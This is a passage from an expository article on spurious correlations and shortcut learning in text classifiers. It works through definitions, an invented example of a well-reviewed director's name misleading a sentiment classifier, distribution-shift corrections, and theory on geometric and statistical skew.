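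Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why a feature that doesn't affect the label may still predict it. One is confounding, where a common cause affects both. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do, so genre predicts the rating. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then look like the better genre, even if the average horror film is no better than the average romantic comedy.

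Ignoring every feature that fails the causal test can throw away useful information. Bell and Wang point out that tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the night would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but brightness could still help to predict them. Veitch and colleagues describe a similar loss in predicting whether shoppers will find a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A classifier that must be invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail.

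### Does the correlation hold elsewhere?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) calls a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The paper compares environments, which are sets of data collected under different circumstances, such as in different places or years. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures and 90% do in another, the link between cows and green backgrounds is unstable, so a classifier should ignore it.

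They also give a numerical example with a cause x₁ and an effect x₂ of the quantity y:

x₁ = noise with variance s  
y = x₁ + noise with variance s  
x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of y from x₁ alone is x₁ itself, whatever the value of s. The best prediction from both variables gives x₁ a weight of 1/(s + 1) and x₂ a weight of s/(s + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where s = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where s = 20. ERM would therefore rely mostly on x₂, and its predictions could be badly wrong in a new environment where something other than y determines x₂.

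By this definition, the link between night-time brightness and tides is acceptable because it is stable. "Pizza" is spurious because, as Eisenstein remarks, it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza. It is much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. "Spielberg" is spurious if the director's films may get worse. Whether "not" is spurious depends on how often people use negation in praise ("not bad") and in criticism, which can vary between groups of writers.

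Choosing the environments is difficult. Bell and Wang argue that no correlation holds in every possible distribution, so a definition that required this would make every correlation spurious. Even the word "wonderful" would not reliably indicate positive sentiment on a website where everyone is sarcastic. Bell and Wang also found that researchers rarely specify which distributions they mean.

Simply comparing environments can also be misleading. Under label shift, the overall share of positive reviews changes, so the share among reviews containing "wonderful" changes too, even if people use the word as before. In the same way, a cough is stronger evidence of flu during a flu epidemic.

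### Should any single word carry information?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two classes, their requirement is

P(positive | word) = 0.5 for every word

On this view, even the word "amazing" should carry no information by itself about whether a review is positive, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic phrase, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole. The word appears mostly in praise, but that is a fact about how people write reviews, and a test of language understanding should not reward a machine for knowing it.

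A spurious correlation can arise when someone draws examples from balanced data but rejects a fraction r of the negative ones that contain a given word. For every positive example with the word, an average of 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positives is 1/(2 − r). If r = 0.18, the share is about 55%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the correlation but makes it easier to detect, since the difference from 50% is about one standard error with 100 occurrences of the word and ten with 10,000.

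Gardner and colleagues accept that a practical review classifier benefits from using the word "amazing". Their definition therefore works better for testing whether a machine understands language than for deciding which features a useful classifier should ignore.

Eisenstein replies that a word can be informative without affecting the label, and can affect the label without being informative. If 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, "pizza" is informative, though swapping the two foods never changes the label. For the opposite case, take a simplified version of Eisenstein's example, with four equally common sentences:

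| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't greasy | Positive |
| The pizza was greasy | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |

"Delicious", "greasy" and "wasn't" each appear once with each label, so they meet Gardner and colleagues' requirement, yet changing any one of them reverses the label. The balance is also lost if people write "was delicious" more often than "wasn't greasy". At least one of these words then becomes informative, even if the data were collected without bias. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which are informative although the label doesn't depend on them.

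Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words leaves other correlations in place. Suppose the training data label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a classifier can memorize the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. They add that people often rely on defaults when a text leaves something out, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is pleased, and that machines need such defaults too.

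The four definitions give these verdicts:

| Word | Reader's judgement | Effect of changing the word | Stability | No informative single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine unless usage changes | Spurious |
| "Spielberg" | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious if the films may get worse | Spurious |
| "pizza" | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious if tastes vary | Spurious |
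| "not" | Unclear | Genuine | Depends on how people use negation | Spurious |

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain the disagreement over "not" with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word would change the label, among examples that have both the word and the label.
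- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

The word "Spielberg" is unlikely to be either necessary or sufficient for a sentiment label, so it is irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary for a negative label, as in "not good", but it isn't sufficient, since "not bad" is praise. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit this definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any word.

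The distinction matters to anyone removing spurious features. Deleting the word "Spielberg" from a review removes no evidence about the reviewer's opinion, but deleting "not" makes "the film is good" and "the film is not good" identical, so no classifier can label both correctly.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When two sentences share most of their words, one often follows from the other. When they removed information about shared words from the network's internal representation, accuracy dropped sharply on the pairs where the overlap was misleading. Removing information about "!!", which they had added to some examples as an irrelevant feature, made little difference.

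Necessary features are also harder to test. A tester can check whether a classifier relies on a name by swapping the name and seeing whether the prediction changes. Changing a necessary feature should often change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the feature and vary the context, which can introduce other difficulties. For example, RoBERTa was tested on sentence pairs that shared many words but in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first. It scored 94% on such pairs from its usual dataset but 56% on pairs from a specially written test. The special test used grammar that was rare in training, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that RoBERTa relied on shared words alone.

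### When does a spurious feature become a shortcut?

A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a classifier learns to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts in these terms. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the model to learn than the core feature.

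In one experiment, researchers trained two networks on pairs of images stacked one above the other. The lower image, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. The upper image was spurious but matched the label perfectly in training. For the first network, the upper images were photographs of aeroplanes and cars, which are harder to tell apart than the clothes. For the second, they were handwritten digits, which are easy to tell apart. Both networks scored over 99% on held-out data that included the upper images. When the researchers blanked out the upper images, the first network still got 99% right, but the second network's accuracy fell to 51%, about the level of guessing.

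Whether a feature is harmful can depend on the model. For example, suppose the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and a white patch appears in the left corner of the image for even digits and the right corner for odd ones. Only a network that takes position into account can use the patch as a shortcut.

### What the training data cannot settle

Deciding which correlations will hold in new cases is an old philosophical problem. *Projection and Projectability*, Corfield's chapter in the 2009 book on dataset shift, connects it to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things first observed before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed before t is then both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first statement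 implies that emeralds first observed later will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

Goodman's answer was that "green" has a record of successful predictions and "grue" does not. Corfield adds that what we know about minerals and light gives no reason why the time of first observation should affect an emerald's colour. He contrasts the rule about emeralds with "all the coins in my pocket are silver", which might be true today but would not stop anyone from adding a copper coin. A director's run of good reviews is more like the coins, since nothing prevents the next film from being bad.

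Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show the same limit with numbers. Suppose that training data come in equal parts from two sources, and that each of two features points to the correct label in a certain share of cases. The data could have arisen in either of two ways:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility: feature A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| First possibility: feature B | 80% | 90% | 85% |
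| Second possibility: feature A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Second possibility: feature B | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Feature A is stable in the first case and feature B in the second, but the combined data have the same joint distribution in both. Lin and colleagues prove the general result that training data alone cannot show which correlations are spurious if the data come from one environment, or from several mixed together without a record of which environment each example came from.

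They confirmed this with two datasets of coloured digits, one in which shape was the stable feature and one in which colour was. A method that tried to infer the environments from the data scored 67% on new data when shape was stable, but only 18% when colour was. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which was given the true environment labels, scored 66% and 85%.

A record of each example's source, date or place can help identify spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the usual practice of shuffling data before splitting them into training and test sets discards this information. But these environment labels are useful only if the spurious correlation varies between environments while the genuine relation stays the same, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes for text classification.

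Knowing how the data came about also helps. Veitch and colleagues derive checks for counterfactual invariance that need only one dataset, provided it records the feature the classifier should ignore. If the writer's verdict produces the text, an invariant classifier's scores should have the same distribution for every director among reviews with the same label. If readers assign the label after reading the text, and confounding links the director to the label, the scores should have the same distribution for every director across all reviews.

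The two conditions generally conflict, so one has to know which applies. In one experiment on product reviews, enforcing the wrong condition made classifiers more sensitive to the feature they were supposed to ignore. Even a classifier that meets the right condition may not be invariant, because a name could raise some scores and lower others without changing their overall distribution.

People can also supply the missing knowledge directly, by marking words as spurious or by editing reviews to show which changes affect the label. This is sometimes necessary. If Spielberg's films had received good reviews in every year and on every website in the training data, comparing years and websites would not reveal that his name is a spurious feature.

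## What happens when a well-reviewed director makes poor films?

Wang and Culotta point out that if Steven Spielberg makes a bad film, a classifier may label its reviews positive because they mention him. They give no figures for this case, but an invented example can show how much accuracy such a classifier would lose and which corrections would help.

### The rule that training favours

Take 10,000 training reviews, half of them positive, and a classifier with two features. One is the review's tone, praise or complaint, which agrees with the label 80% of the time. The other is whether the review names a certain director, which 9% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones do. Assume that tone is equally reliable whether or not the name appears. The reviews then divide as follows:

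| Features | Positive | Negative | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director named, praise | 360 | 10 | Positive |
| Director named, complaint | 90 | 40 | Positive |
| Not named, praise | 3,640 | 990 | Positive |
| Not named, complaint | 910 | 3,960 | Negative |

The second row, for a review that names the director but complains, is surprising. The odds of a positive review start out even. The name multiplies them by 9 because it is nine times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and a complaining tone multiplies them by 20%/80%, or 1/4. The final odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. The best rule for the training data therefore labels every review that names the director as positive, even if the review complains.

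With enough data, logistic regression would find the same rule. If praise counts as +1 and complaint as −1, tone gets a weight of 1.39, the name gets 2.28 and the constant is −0.08. For a complaining review that contains the name, the sum is 2.28 − 1.39 − 0.08 = 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25.

Real classifiers make similar mistakes. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes one that labelled "Really good movie" as negative. In its training data, people tended to write "film" in favourable reviews and "movie" in unfavourable ones. "Good" had a weight of 0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, so the two nearly cancelled out.

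In the invented example, the rule that uses the name is right on 450 of the 500 reviews that mention the director, or 90%, while tone alone would be right on 80% of them. On the other 9,500 reviews, the two rules give the same answers and are right 80% of the time. Overall, the rule that uses the name is right 80.5% of the time and tone alone 80%, so the classifier that uses the name would score higher on a large enough held-out test.

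### After the poor films

Now suppose the director makes several poor films. The name still appears in 5% of reviews, but only 20% of those reviews are positive. To isolate this change, we assume that half of all reviews are still positive and that tone is as reliable as before.

Of 10,000 new reviews, 500 name the director, and 400 of those are negative. The classifier labels all 500 positive, so its accuracy on reviews that name the director falls from 90% to 20%. It still gets 80% of the other 9,500 right, so its overall accuracy falls only to 77%. A classifier that used tone alone would still score 80%, both on reviews that name the director and overall.

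More generally, if a share s of the reviews with the name are positive, the overall accuracy is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × s = 76% + 0.05s

This equals 80% when s is 80%, so using the name improves accuracy only while more than 80% of the reviews that mention the director are positive. It can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, if all of those reviews are positive, and lower it by at most four, if none are. Using the name gains half a point while the director's reputation lasts and loses three points if it collapses as described. If average accuracy is all that matters, the name is worth using as long as the chance of a collapse is below one in seven.

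The overall loss is small because the name is rare. A fall of 70 points on 5% of the reviews lowers the average by 3.5 points. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, saw the same effect in real film reviews from IMDb. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews among those of horror films varied from 10% to 90%, while the overall shares of positive reviews and of horror films stayed the same in training and test data. Overall accuracy changed only modestly, which they attribute to the small number of horror films.

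The effect was much larger when the researchers predicted from tweets whether users lived in New York or Los Angeles, and varied how gender was related to city. Half of these users were women, so the change affected everyone. When the relation differed most between training and test data, ordinary logistic regression was about 20 points less accurate than a version that adjusted for gender.

Such reversals also happen without an experimenter creating them. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to identify Canadian politicians' parties from speeches given in parliament when the Liberals governed. A classifier could therefore learn to tell government speeches from opposition speeches instead of Liberals from Conservatives. They tested the classifiers on a later parliament, when the Conservatives governed, so every cue to who was in government indicated the wrong party.

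### One change, several kinds of shift

The kind of shift in the director example depends on which features the classifier uses. With both tone and name, the relation between features and label has changed:

| Features | Reviews before | Chance of positive before | Reviews after | Chance of positive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director named, praise | 370 | 97% | 160 | 50% |
| Director named, complaint | 130 | 69% | 340 | 6% |
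| Not named, praise | 4,630 | 79% | 4,840 | 81% |
| Not named, complaint | 4,870 | 19% | 4,660 | 21% |

This is concept shift, although the mix of inputs has changed too, with more than twice as many complaining reviews that name the director. (The small changes in the last two rows occur because the example keeps half of all reviews positive. With fewer positive reviews naming the director, more of the others must be positive.)

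For a person who reads the full reviews, the change is instead covariate shift, because only the mix of texts has changed. "Spielberg's latest is a tedious mess" was a negative review before the poor films and still is. The two-feature classifier lacks most of the information in the full review, much as a table of census data may lack the column that explains someone's income.

For a classifier that uses only tone, nothing has changed. Half the reviews still praise, and 80% of those that do are still positive.

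Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, give a way to measure these differences. Mix equal numbers of old and new reviews, and let t record which set each review came from. Then

I(x, y; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t|x)

The left side is the total shift: how much information, in bits, a review's features and label together give about whether it is old or new. The first term on the right is the part that the features reveal alone, which measures covariate shift. The second is what the label adds once the features are known, which measures concept shift. Applied to the director example, the formula gives these values:

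| Features used | Covariate shift (bits) | Concept shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0 | 0 |
| Name | 0 | 0.021 |
| Tone and name | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Full text, if it settles the label | At least 0.021 | 0 |

Federici and colleagues prove that if there is any concept shift, a flexible model that fits the training data perfectly must make some error on the new data. Dropping the right feature can reduce the shift. Here, dropping the name removes it, but dropping tone increases it from 0.014 to 0.021 bits. A method that discards information without regard to its source could therefore increase the shift.

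Adding a feature that records each film's quality can also help. Suppose 95% of reviews of the director's good films and 15% of reviews of the poor ones are positive, and these rates never change. If poor films account for 1/16 of the reviews that mention the director before the change and 15/16 after it, the share of positive reviews falls from 90% to 20%, as in the example. Among films of the same quality, however, the relation between the director's name and the label would be stable.

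In this version, the film's quality is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the text and the label. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that a change in such a variable can cause covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at the same time. They recommend adding features that carry information about the hidden variable, even if those features don't affect the label themselves. For film reviews, the film's title or release year might work.

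In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the observed variable within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the variable's mean, corrected the sign. Adding a feature related to the hidden variable improved the predictions further. That approach would need some training reviews of the director's poor films, or of similar films, to show what the extra feature means.

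### Four groups whose shares change

Another way to describe the change is to sort the reviews by both label and name. Each of the four resulting groups contains the same kinds of review as before, at least as far as tone is concerned, but makes up a different share of the data. This is subpopulation shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define it by writing the old and new distributions as mixtures of the same groups:

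P_train = Σ α_g P_g and P_test = Σ β_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution within group g, and α_g and β_g are its shares of the old and new data. In the director example, the shares are:

| Group | Old share | New share | Importance weight | Accuracy using the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, director named | 4.5% | 1% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Negative, director named | 0.5% | 4% | 8 | 0% |
| Positive, not named | 45.5% | 49% | 1.08 | 80% |
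| Negative, not named | 49.5% | 46% | 0.93 | 80% |

The classifier's accuracy within each group doesn't change. It got every negative review with the director's name wrong from the start, but these made up only 0.5% of the training data. These reviews, for which the name predicts the wrong label, are the minority group, and the positive reviews with the name are the majority group. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for this classifier and 80% for one that uses tone alone, both before and after the change.

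Yang and colleagues also break down the probability of a label to show where a spurious feature has its effect. Let c be the core features and a the other attributes, so that in the example c is the tone and a is whether the review names the director. Then

P(y|x) = [P(c|y)/P(c)] × [P(a|y, c)/P(a|c)] × P(y)

In the training data, a complaining review that includes the director's name has a positive label with probability 0.4 × 3.46 × 0.5 = 0.69. After the poor films, that probability falls to 0.4 × 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.06. Only the middle factor, which describes the link between the name and the label, has changed.

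Yang and colleagues use a definition of spurious correlation in which the link between the feature and the label disappears in the new data. The director's case is worse because the link between the name and positive reviews reverses. If it had only disappeared, half the reviews with the name would be positive and overall accuracy would be 78.5%.

If someone knew the new shares of the four groups, importance weighting would correct the problem. Each negative review with the name would get a weight of 4%/0.5% = 8. Among complaining reviews with the name, the 90 positive ones would then count as 20 and the 40 negative ones as 320, so training would favour labelling these reviews negative. The weighted rule scores 80% on the new reviews.

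Weighting relies heavily on very few examples. Only 50 of the 10,000 training reviews are negative and name the director. By the formula for effective sample size, the 500 weighted reviews that name the director carry about as much information as 78 unweighted ones. With only 1,000 training reviews, about five would be negative and name the director.

Groups this small are common in real data. Yang and colleagues examined 12 datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training data. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the smallest group makes up 0.3%.

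If the groups' new shares of the data are unknown, one option is to prepare for the worst possible mixture. The average loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group, and equals it when the data consist only of that group. Minimizing the worst-case loss over all possible shares is therefore the same as minimizing the loss on the worst group. By that standard, the rule that uses only tone is better.

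### Why the label-shift correction goes wrong

The classifier labels 53.4% of the new reviews positive, up from 51.3% of the old ones, although the share that are actually positive is still 50%. Someone who noticed only the increase might suspect label shift. The test that Lipton and colleagues propose for label shift compares these two rates, so with enough reviews it would wrongly indicate a change in the share of positive reviews.

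The confusion-matrix method makes the same mistake. In the training data, the classifier labelled 81.8% of positive reviews and 20.8% of negative ones as positive. If q is the new share of positive reviews and those rates still hold, then

0.818q + 0.208(1 − q) = 0.534

which gives q = 0.326/0.610, or about 53%. The expectation-maximization method, applied to the classifier's probabilities, would settle at about 52%.

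Both methods assume that positive and negative reviews each look the same as before. But the share of positive reviews that name the director has fallen from 9% to 2%, and the share of negative reviews that do has risen from 1% to 8%. Correcting the classifier's outputs with the 53% estimate would change none of its answers. It would raise the classifier's probability that a complaining review that names the director is positive from 69% to 72%, when the true figure is now 6%.

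Comparing the old and new reviews would reveal the error. Reviews that contain complaints and name the director made up 1.8% of the old positive reviews and 0.8% of the old negative ones. Label shift would change only the proportions of positive and negative reviews, so such reviews could make up at most 1.8% of the new set. They make up 3.4%, which rules out label shift but does not by itself show what happened instead.

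### Correcting the reviews with the name separately

The label-shift method works if we apply it only to reviews that name the director. Of these, 32% now have a praising tone. If tone still agrees with the label 80% of the time, the share s of positive reviews among them satisfies

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.32

so s = 0.12/0.6 = 20%, which is correct. This calculation has to use tone or the classifier's probabilities. The classifier's final labels are no help because it labels every review with the name positive.

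Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, develop this idea into a general method. In what they call conditional probability shift, the chance of each label given some feature z changes, but the distribution of the other features x given the label and z stays the same. Their example is a disease whose rate rises from 40% to 50% among older people and falls from 20% to 10% among younger ones. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall rate stays at 30%, so a method that checks only the overall rate would miss the change.

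Their correction works like the one for label shift, but uses each label's old and new shares among examples with the same z. For a review that contains complaints and the director's name, the positive label gets a weight of 0.69 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.15 and the negative label gets 0.31 × 0.8/0.1 = 2.46. The corrected probability that the review is positive is 0.15/(0.15 + 2.46), or 6%, as in the table above.

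Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate the new P(y|z) without labels by fitting a form of logistic regression with expectation-maximization. In their tests on synthetic data and hospital records, the method was more accurate than label-shift corrections, especially when the overall class shares had not changed.

The method requires someone to choose z, and nobody will treat the reviews that name the director separately unless they suspect the name matters. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) uses a related assumption, sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features change together while the distribution of the other features, given those, stays the same. Neither assumption would help if the classifier used only the name, because the name appears in 5% of reviews both times and the inputs would not show that most of those reviews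 had become negative.

### How Wang and Culotta looked for words like "Spielberg"

Wang and Culotta wanted to find spurious words without having people judge the whole vocabulary. They trained classifiers to recognize positive sentiment in sentences from reviews of films and Kindle books, and toxic language in tweets and comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. For each dataset, they fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression and picked out the words with the largest weights, between 270 and 366 per dataset.

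For each sentence containing a given word, they then searched other sentences for the most similar context without that word. They used the language model BERT to measure similarity, comparing up to five words on either side. One review's "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched another's "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences were positive, which suggests that the name made no difference. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", but the first came from a positive sentence and the second from a negative one.

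With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of a word is the average difference between the labels of its N matched pairs:

τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where s is a sentence containing the word and s* is its match. The "Spielberg" pair contributes 0 to the average for "Spielberg", and the "refreshing" pair contributes 2 to the average for "refreshing".

A poor match can make this estimate misleading, because the two sentences may have different labels for reasons unrelated to the word. Wang and Culotta therefore gave a second classifier both the estimated effects and measures of how similar the matches were. They trained it on words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8).

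The table shows how well this word classifier ranked spurious words above genuine ones. An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.776 means it scored a randomly chosen spurious word higher than a randomly chosen genuine one 77.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Dataset | Texts | Words marked spurious / genuine | AUC | AUC when trained on the other dataset for the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
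| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 20,232 | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 15,216 | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 6,774 | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are good enough to suggest which words a person should check, but deleting words automatically would remove many genuine ones. Some errors occurred because a genuine word appeared too rarely to have good matches. However, a word classifier trained on Kindle reviews also gave "Spielberg" a high probability of being spurious in film reviews, so people may not need to mark new words for every dataset.

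Wang and Culotta next removed words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They had no later reviews in which the correlations had reversed, so they tested on majority and minority groups from the same collections. The minority group included negative sentences containing "Spielberg" and positive ones containing "Seagal".

On the minority groups, removing words raised AUC by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews, and raised accuracy by up to 20% for Wikipedia comments and 30% for tweets. AUC fell by about 20% on the majority groups of both review datasets. Combined results for the two groups gradually got worse because the majority groups were larger.

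Keeping only words from a standard list of positive and negative terms worked less well. The list lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a book review, and a fixed list handles "joke" the same way whether it describes a funny scene or a bad film.

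## Why do classifiers rely on shortcuts when better evidence is available?

In the director example, using the name made sense because tone agreed with the label only 80% of the time. That reason doesn't explain why classifiers trained on full reviews still give weight to words like "Spielberg", because the full text usually shows whether the reviewer liked the film.

### When the shortcut adds information

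*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a task with a core feature and a spurious feature, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 for the core feature and 4 for the spurious one. The most accurate classifier divides each feature by its noise variance and adds the results, so the weights are 1 and 0.25. It is right 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the core feature alone. Any training method that minimizes errors on such data will therefore use the spurious feature.

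If the variance of the core feature's noise falls to 0.01, its weight rises to 100 and the spurious feature hardly affects the prediction. With no noise, the core feature determines the label and the spurious feature adds no information.

Many tasks are close to this noiseless case. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bird photographs, in which the bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, whatever the background. P(y|x) then depends only on the core feature and stays the same when the backgrounds change, so a classifier that had learned the true P(y|x) would keep working. The shift therefore reveals a mistake made in training, which produced the wrong rule even though a better one fitted the data perfectly.

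### A dataset with no failure

To find out why this happens, Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the simplest task in which it does. Their first attempt, which failed, used a core feature that always equals the label and a spurious feature that equals the label in the majority group and the opposite label in the minority group.

The margin of an example is its label, +1 or −1, multiplied by the classifier's score. A positive margin means the classifier is right, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression approaches the same boundary as training continues.

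If the weights are w_c for the core feature and w_s for the spurious one, the margin is w_c + w_s in the majority group and w_c − w_s in the minority group. Setting w_c = 1 and w_s = 0 gives both groups a margin of 1. Any nonzero w_s lowers the margin of one group, so w_c would have to increase to bring that margin back to 1. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the spurious feature no weight, even if 99% of the examples are in the majority group.

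Nagarajan and colleagues identify two important differences between real data and this example, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues trained max-margin classifiers to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and found that the weights had to be larger when there were more training examples. They suspect this is because a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult examples.

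The minority group is small, so it may contain no hard examples. If 1% of examples are hard, a majority group of 990 will contain about ten of them, while a minority group of 10 has a 90% chance of containing none. A classifier using the core feature can then separate the minority group with small weights but needs large weights for the majority group.

Suppose the core feature, multiplied by the label, is 0.5 for the hardest majority example and 2 for the hardest minority example. The spurious feature is still +1 or −1. Two classifiers give every training example a margin of at least 1:

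| | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight | 2 | 0.8 |
| Spurious weight | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 1 |
| Margin of hardest majority example | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of hardest minority example | 4 | 1 |
| Margin of hardest majority example if its spurious feature reverses | 1 | −0.2 |

The two classifiers get every training example right. The one that uses both features has smaller weights, so it is the max-margin classifier. After the spurious feature reverses, it gets the hard example wrong.

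Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority group by core features alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. (The size is the square root of the sum of squares.) Leaving out some small terms, the weight on a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1 satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

In the table, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the bounds on the spurious weight are 0 and 3, and the actual weight of 0.6 lies between them. If r falls to 0.01, the spurious weight must be at least 0.8. As r approaches 1, meaning that the minority group is as hard to separate as the whole set, the upper bound falls to zero.

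The prediction held for the digits. The researchers added a spurious feature and varied how often it agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 100%. The stronger the correlation, the less accurate the max-margin classifier was on test data in which the feature always pointed to the wrong label.

A classifier can fail in a related way even when the training data contain no visible spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of cats and dogs, most with a bluish tint and a few with a greenish one. The tint had no relation to the label, but accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test photographs were greenish. They traced the drop to a less obvious correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

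### Statistical skew

Training usually stops long before gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier, so the trained classifier can still rely on the spurious feature even in the simple dataset where the max-margin classifier ignores it.

At the start of training, every example has the same influence on the weights. If a share p of the examples are in the majority group, the first step increases the spurious weight p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times as much as the core weight. With p = 0.9, the spurious weight grows 80% as much as the core weight. Later steps correct this very slowly, because they get smaller as the classifier becomes more confident and the loss shrinks.

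For the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy at large margins, Nagarajan and colleagues find the weights exactly. After training time t (the number of steps multiplied by their size, for very small steps),

w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)  
w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With p = 0.9, these equations give:

| Training time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / core weight |
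|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight never goes back down. It matters less only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic, so reducing the ratio of spurious to core weight from 0.13 to 0.08 takes a hundred times as much training. All of these classifiers correctly classify the four kinds of example in the dataset, but they would fail on a new example with a weak core feature or an unusually strong spurious feature.

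Statistical skew is hard to observe on its own in a neural network because most datasets also have geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by making copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one, which doesn't change the geometry. Networks trained on this set relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained without the duplicates, both for digits and for photographs of ten kinds of object.

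Importance weights can cancel statistical skew but not geometric skew. This is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that the weights' effect on a large network fades as training continues.

### Large margins and memorized exceptions

Puli and colleagues show that the preference for small weights can lead to worse-than-chance accuracy. In their main example, each input has 300 features. One is exactly the label, +1 or −1. Another is a shortcut with a value of +10 or −10, whose sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

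The classifier got every training example right, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples whose shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the rest. The training loss had fallen to about a billionth, so the optimization had not stalled. The model also had fewer weights than training examples, which should have made memorization difficult.

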